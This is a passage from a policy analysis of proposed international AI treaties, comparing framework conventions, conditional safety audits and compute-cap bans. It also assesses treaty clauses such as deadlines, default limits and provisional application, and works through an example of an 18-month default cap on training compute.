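Villalobos and Maas would write firm duties into the convention wherever states already agree, and general duties elsewhere. An international body would check compliance from the start. If states refused that, the convention could set up a basic system, which the conference of the parties could develop without a protocol. The convention would also list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps within set periods, and states could add others.

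They believe states are close to agreeing on some prohibitions, for instance on highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that may not share human goals, or that many people could easily misuse. Part of their evidence is that UN resolutions call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but governments can endorse those words without accepting any ban. For now, the firm duties would probably cover only testing and incident reports.

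#### CIGI's convention and its protocols

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues published their *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) through the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They list nine possible protocols under three aims: sharing the benefits of AI, addressing its global risks, and making decisions about it that the world accepts as legitimate.

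Under the plan that Scholefield and colleagues describe, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate means of control existed. Negotiators would know from the start what the later limit was for, though they would still have to turn each level into a test or a number.

The promise of benefits might attract poorer countries. But states ratify each protocol separately, so a government could accept the one on benefits and refuse the one on safety. Negotiators could require members to join both, but that could cause a delay like the one over the Pandemic Agreement's annex.

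#### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would require developers of models above a compute threshold to pass audits of the model, their information security and their risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Some governments already have such institutes and EU law sets a compute threshold, so parts of the plan could start quickly.

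The power to pause is the hardest part to agree on. An institute may get full access only to models built in its own country, so the other institutes would have to trust its results. The United States is unlikely to let foreign officials stop an American company, but if only American officials could do so, China would have little reason to rely on them.

Proposals also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Akash Wasil, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, want developers to show that a model is safe before they continue. Others expect governments to prove that it is dangerous. If the inspectors cannot agree, work stops under the first rule but continues under the second. The first rule would make the treaty work much more like a ban, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe.

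#### A ban from the first day

Scher and colleagues put their thresholds into the treaty itself. A band of smaller training runs would remain legal, but only if both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site consented in writing. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Governments would start monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 1,000 by the tenth, and would finish with the smallest clusters within two years.

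An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Emergency changes to a threshold would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved them. The two could also amend the treaty for every party, while the others could only make recommendations. This would give the two rivals equal power, but India or France might not want to ratify a treaty that two other countries could amend.

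The council would also have to agree on every special inspection of a suspected site, so a member under suspicion could block an inspection of its own territory. To reduce this problem, the draft lets both countries use their own intelligence services to check compliance and forbids interference with satellites and similar methods.

States outside the agreement could not obtain AI chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment or hand them over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms go further than those of earlier treaties. A government afraid of being trapped in the agreement would probably object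 more to these terms than to the cap itself.

The drafters call their numbers guesses and say that a real treaty might keep them out of the main text. They also sketch a hypothetical route to the ban, with no dates for its three stages. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, move on to confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and negotiate the ban only in the third stage. On that route, the numbers-first plan would begin much as a framework convention does, with reporting and no limit, though between two states.

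### Clauses that could keep a limit from stalling

A fixed deadline is the easiest clause to accept, because governments lose little by missing it. A major power might still refuse one if it expected to be blamed for failure. Negotiators met the Berlin Mandate's 1997 deadline by agreeing the Kyoto Protocol, but other deadlines have achieved little. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on services required members to finish rules on emergency safeguards within three years. Members postponed the deadline several times, then tied it to a wider round of trade talks that never ended.

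A default limit gives parties more to lose if they fail to agree on a number. The whaling commission adopted the clearest example in 1982, when it set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986 and promised to consider other limits by 1990. Members have never reached the three-quarters majority needed to raise the limit, so zero still applies. However, Norway used its right to object and still hunts whales commercially, and Japan left the commission in 2019. An AI power might refuse a default limit because a minority of parties could keep it in place indefinitely.

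The law of treaties lets states agree to apply a treaty provisionally between signature and entry into force. Governments applied the GATT, the world's main trade agreement, this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar less formally. In 1974 they signed a treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty took effect only in 1990, but from 1976 both countries said they would respect the cap.

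Early application of an AI treaty could save years, which matters because a fixed number goes out of date quickly. But it can also bind a government that never ratifies. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally without ratifying it. In 2014 arbitrators relied on that treaty when they ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The US Senate would probably see early application of an AI cap as a way around its own vote.

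The Montreal Protocol is the main precedent for adjusting limits by vote. Parties must still agree on a first number some other way, but being able to adjust it later makes a cautious one more useful. If they can lower a cap quickly as algorithms improve, supporters can accept a high one at the start. A major power might reject such votes because other states could tighten the limit against its will. Scher and colleagues avoid that objection by giving both powers a veto, but either power could then stop the cap from keeping up with the technology.

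Market penalties have two precedents, the Montreal Protocol's trade rules and the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which links access to civilian nuclear technology to inspections. Villalobos and Maas would make access to members' markets depend on meeting international standards for managing risk. Scholefield and colleagues report a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an international body to certify states, with certified states restricting trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Such rules could persuade smaller countries that need chips or customers to join. The United States would probably treat the rules as a trade barrier if others wrote them, and China would want an end to American chip controls in return for joining.

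Of the five clauses, only the default number sets a limit when talks fail. The others bring a limit forward, extend it to more states or keep it current.

### An illustration: eighteen months and a default

Suppose states sign a convention that obliges them to report large training runs and gives the conference of the parties 18 months from signature to agree on a cap. If the conference fails to agree, no company in a member state may train a model with more than 10 times the compute of the largest run completed by the day of signature. States accept this default when they ratify the convention, so it needs no second ratification, and they can change it only by consensus.

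If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach about 11 times their starting size by the deadline, and the default limit would hold them at roughly that size. If they grew 2.5-fold a year, they would reach only about 4 times their starting size, and the default would not restrict anyone for another year.

In the successful case, governments file their first reports after six months and spend the next few months agreeing on how to count post-training. One large state wants a cap of 5 and strong inspections, while another would prefer no cap. In month 18 they adopt a protocol that sets the cap at 20 and lets inspectors into data centres. The first state has accepted a higher cap in exchange for the second accepting inspections. The default cap of 10 applies until the protocol takes effect, so the second state has a reason to ratify quickly.

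If the talks deadlock, the outcome depends on the default. The table assumes that the two states bargain only over the number.

| Rule if talks fail | Would another number suit both states better? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | No, the reluctant state already has what it wants | No limit |
| Cap of 10 | No, one wants it lower and the other higher | The cap stays at 10 |
| Cap of 1 | Yes, both prefer 5 | They have a reason to agree on 5 or more |

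A moderate default does little to encourage agreement, because it is likely to become the permanent limit. A very strict default gives both sides a reason to agree, but the reluctant state would take a large risk by signing, since the other state could hold out and leave it with a cap of 1.

Three gaps could defeat the default even if everyone signed:

- **Slow ratification.** If the convention is not in force by month 18, the default binds nobody. Starting the clock at entry into force would not help, because an opponent could then delay the deadline by not ratifying. Provisional application would cover only the states that accept it.
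- **Early exit.** With twelve months' notice, a government that had ratified quickly could announce its departure in month 6 and be free when the default arrived. Montreal's bar on giving notice during the first four years would prevent this.
- **A rush before the deadline.** If the rule covers only new training runs, companies could start very large ones in month 17 and finish them months later. It would have to count all the compute used after the deadline, including in runs already under way.

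The larger difficulty is that, before signing, a government will bargain over a default cap of 10 in the convention as hard as it would over a cap in a protocol. The default therefore brings forward the dispute that a framework convention is meant to postpone. A default is most useful when states can accept a loose limit now but cannot yet agree on a tight one. In late 2026 the United States does not accept even a loose limit. Negotiators could try to win it over with a default of 1,000, but at fivefold annual growth no company would reach that size for more than four years.
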